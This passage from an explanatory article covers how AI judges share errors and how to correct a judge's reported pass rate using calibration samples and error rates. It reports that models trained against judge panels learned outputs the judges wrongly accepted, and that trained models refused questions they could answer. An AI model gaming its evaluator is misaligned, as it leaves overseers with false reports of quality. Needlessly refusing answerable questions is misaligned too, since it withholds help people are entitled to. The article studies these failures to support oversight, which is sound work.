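Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a different kind of judge would make different errors. Decision models are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The researchers took the 84 most confident errors made by one such model, Perplexity's Decider, with 12 from each of seven datasets. Three ordinary AI judges then assessed the same items and repeated the error in 218 of 252 judgments (86.5%).

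Judges that share a general tendency, such as scoring low, will often agree by accident. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore calculated how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. From those rates, they expected the judges to repeat 47.9% of the errors, or about 121. For Jev, another decision model, the judges repeated 242 of 252 errors, when about 127 were expected. On a dataset of learners' essays, however, the judges repeated the Decider's errors no more often than expected.

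These results show that judges share errors, but not that they share leniency. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and the ordinary judges scored work lower on average than people did. Many of Jev's most confident errors were on items where the human raters disagreed. The Decider's training data included labels by an OpenAI model from the same family as one of the three judges, which could explain some of the overlap.

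The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice tests and found that more capable models' mistakes were more alike, even across developers. The models were answering questions rather than judging outputs, but a model that makes a certain mistake when answering will probably overlook the same mistake when judging.

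Training against a panel can make shared errors worse. Zhou built a panel of three judges from different developers that accepted an answer only if all three did. Before training, the panel accepted about 41% of the model's wrong answers. After the model was trained with the panel's verdict as its reward, the panel accepted about 73%. A fourth judge, not used in training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%, so the model had not just learned the quirks of those three judges. Yue and Vance had a similar result when they trained two models on the majority vote of five judges. The models still refused questions about 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew.

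Zhou argues that no voting rule can solve this if every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. A wrong answer that looks plausible enough will win all the votes. This suggests choosing judges that use different methods rather than judges from different developers. A judge that runs the program, solves the problem first or checks a list of facts has a better chance of catching what the others miss.

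### Correcting a reported pass rate

Developers often use judges to estimate what share of a model's outputs are sound. Even a judge that misses most flaws can be useful for this, because developers who know its error rates can correct the estimate. Lee and colleagues adapt a correction that epidemiologists have used for imperfect medical tests since the 1970s.

Let θ be the true share of sound outputs, a the share of sound outputs that the judge accepts, and d its detection rate. The judge's pass rate, p, includes the sound outputs it accepts and the flawed ones it misses:

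p = θ × a + (1 − θ) × (1 − d)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + d − 1) ÷ (a + d − 1)

In the opening example of 1,000 outputs, the judge accepted 96% of sound outputs, caught 25% of flawed ones and passed about 94.4% overall. The formula gives (0.944 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.194 ÷ 0.21, or 92.4%. The true share of sound outputs was 92.5%, which the formula recovers exactly from the unrounded pass rate of 94.425%. Dividing by 0.21 makes any error in the pass rate almost five times as large, so rounding that rate by 0.025 percentage points moved the answer by about 0.12 points.

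In practice, a and d are unknown, so the correction needs a calibration sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. The sample needs enough sound outputs to estimate a and enough flawed ones to estimate d. If only 7.5% of outputs are flawed, people would have to label more than 1,300 random outputs to find 100 flawed ones. They can plant flaws instead, but the judge may find those easier to catch than natural ones.

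The table shows the resulting uncertainty when the sample contains 100 sound and 100 flawed outputs. It applies Lee and colleagues' variance formula to the example and assumes that the judge has assessed an unlimited number of other outputs.

| Judge's detection rate | a + d − 1 | 95% interval around the corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.21 | about ±17 points |
| 50% | 0.46 | about ±8 points |
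| 90% | 0.86 | about ±4 points |

With the 25% judge, the true share could be anywhere from about 75% to 100%. Most of that uncertainty comes from error in a, the acceptance rate for sound work, because nearly all the outputs are sound and dividing by a small number magnifies the error. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend an uneven sample. Here, about 170 sound and 30 flawed outputs would narrow the interval to about ±14 points.

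Ignoring this judge would be far more efficient. If people labelled 200 random outputs and counted the sound ones, the interval would be about ±4 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels directly, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

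The correction also assumes that the judge's a and d are the same on the calibration sample as on the outputs being scored, though the share of flawed outputs can differ. Training against the judge breaks this assumption. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and caught about 35% of wrong ones, and with these rates the correction gives the right accuracy, 21%. Applying the same rates to the 93.8% pass rate after training would give a corrected accuracy of about 92%, when the true accuracy was 20%.

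The judge's detection rate can fall even when no model is trained against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones, so a calibration sample from last year's model may not suit this year's. Filtering can also lower the detection rate on the outputs that remain. In the example of 100 outputs, the two kinds of flaw are equally common before filtering, and the judge detects 57.5% of flaws on average. If its misses were random, it would detect only about 33% of the flaws in the accepted outputs, because most of those flaws are subtle.

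Where a judge's accuracy varies with something observable, such as the length of an output, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping outputs by that feature, estimating the judge's error rates in each group, correcting each group's score and averaging the results. This can't be done directly for conspicuous and subtle flaws, since nobody knows which kind an output contains before finding the flaw. The people who label the calibration sample also need to recognise subtle flaws. If they overlook an allergy missing from a note, they will label the note as sound, and the corrected score will include the same error.

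Even a perfect correction describes only the whole set of outputs. In the example of 1,000 outputs, it shows that about 56 of the 944 accepted outputs are flawed, but not which ones. That may be enough to compare two models, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to sign a particular note.

### What a pass is worth

For a single output, the judge's error rates show how much an acceptance should reassure a supervisor about a particular flaw:

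odds of the flaw after a pass = odds before × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

The odds here are the ratio of outputs that have the flaw to sound ones. In the example of 100 outputs, a pass multiplies the odds of a conspicuous flaw by 0.10, but the odds of a subtle one by 0.78. If the judge flags flawed and sound outputs equally often, the factor is 1 and the supervisor learns nothing from a pass. The factor was 1 for the ordering assistant's gate, because it flagged nothing in its batch of 100 rounds, and close to 1 for some of Fox and colleagues' whole-note judges when the flaw was an omission.

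A supervisor therefore needs the detection rate for the specific flaw they fear. An average over all flaws can hide it, as in the example, where the 57.5% average matches the rate for neither kind of flaw. One way to measure this rate is to plant the flaw in sound, recent outputs from the model and give the judge both versions. The share of originals that the judge flags is the false-alarm rate. With 100 pairs, a measured detection rate of 25% has a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 34%. Natural flaws may be harder to catch than planted ones, so the measured rate is better treated as an optimistic estimate.

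If the judge also supplies the training reward, one measurement isn't enough. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Zhou's hidden answers show why it is useful to keep one check out of the reward, since the judge's acceptance rate gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. Yue and Vance recommend breaking refusals down by kind of question, because overall accuracy and refusal rates hid the loss of a whole category.

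When the judge rarely catches a flaw, people can look for it directly in a random sample of accepted outputs. In the filtering example, a reviewer who could recognise the subtle flaw would find about four cases in 50 accepted outputs. Rarer flaws need larger samples. If only one in 1,000 accepted outputs had the flaw, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
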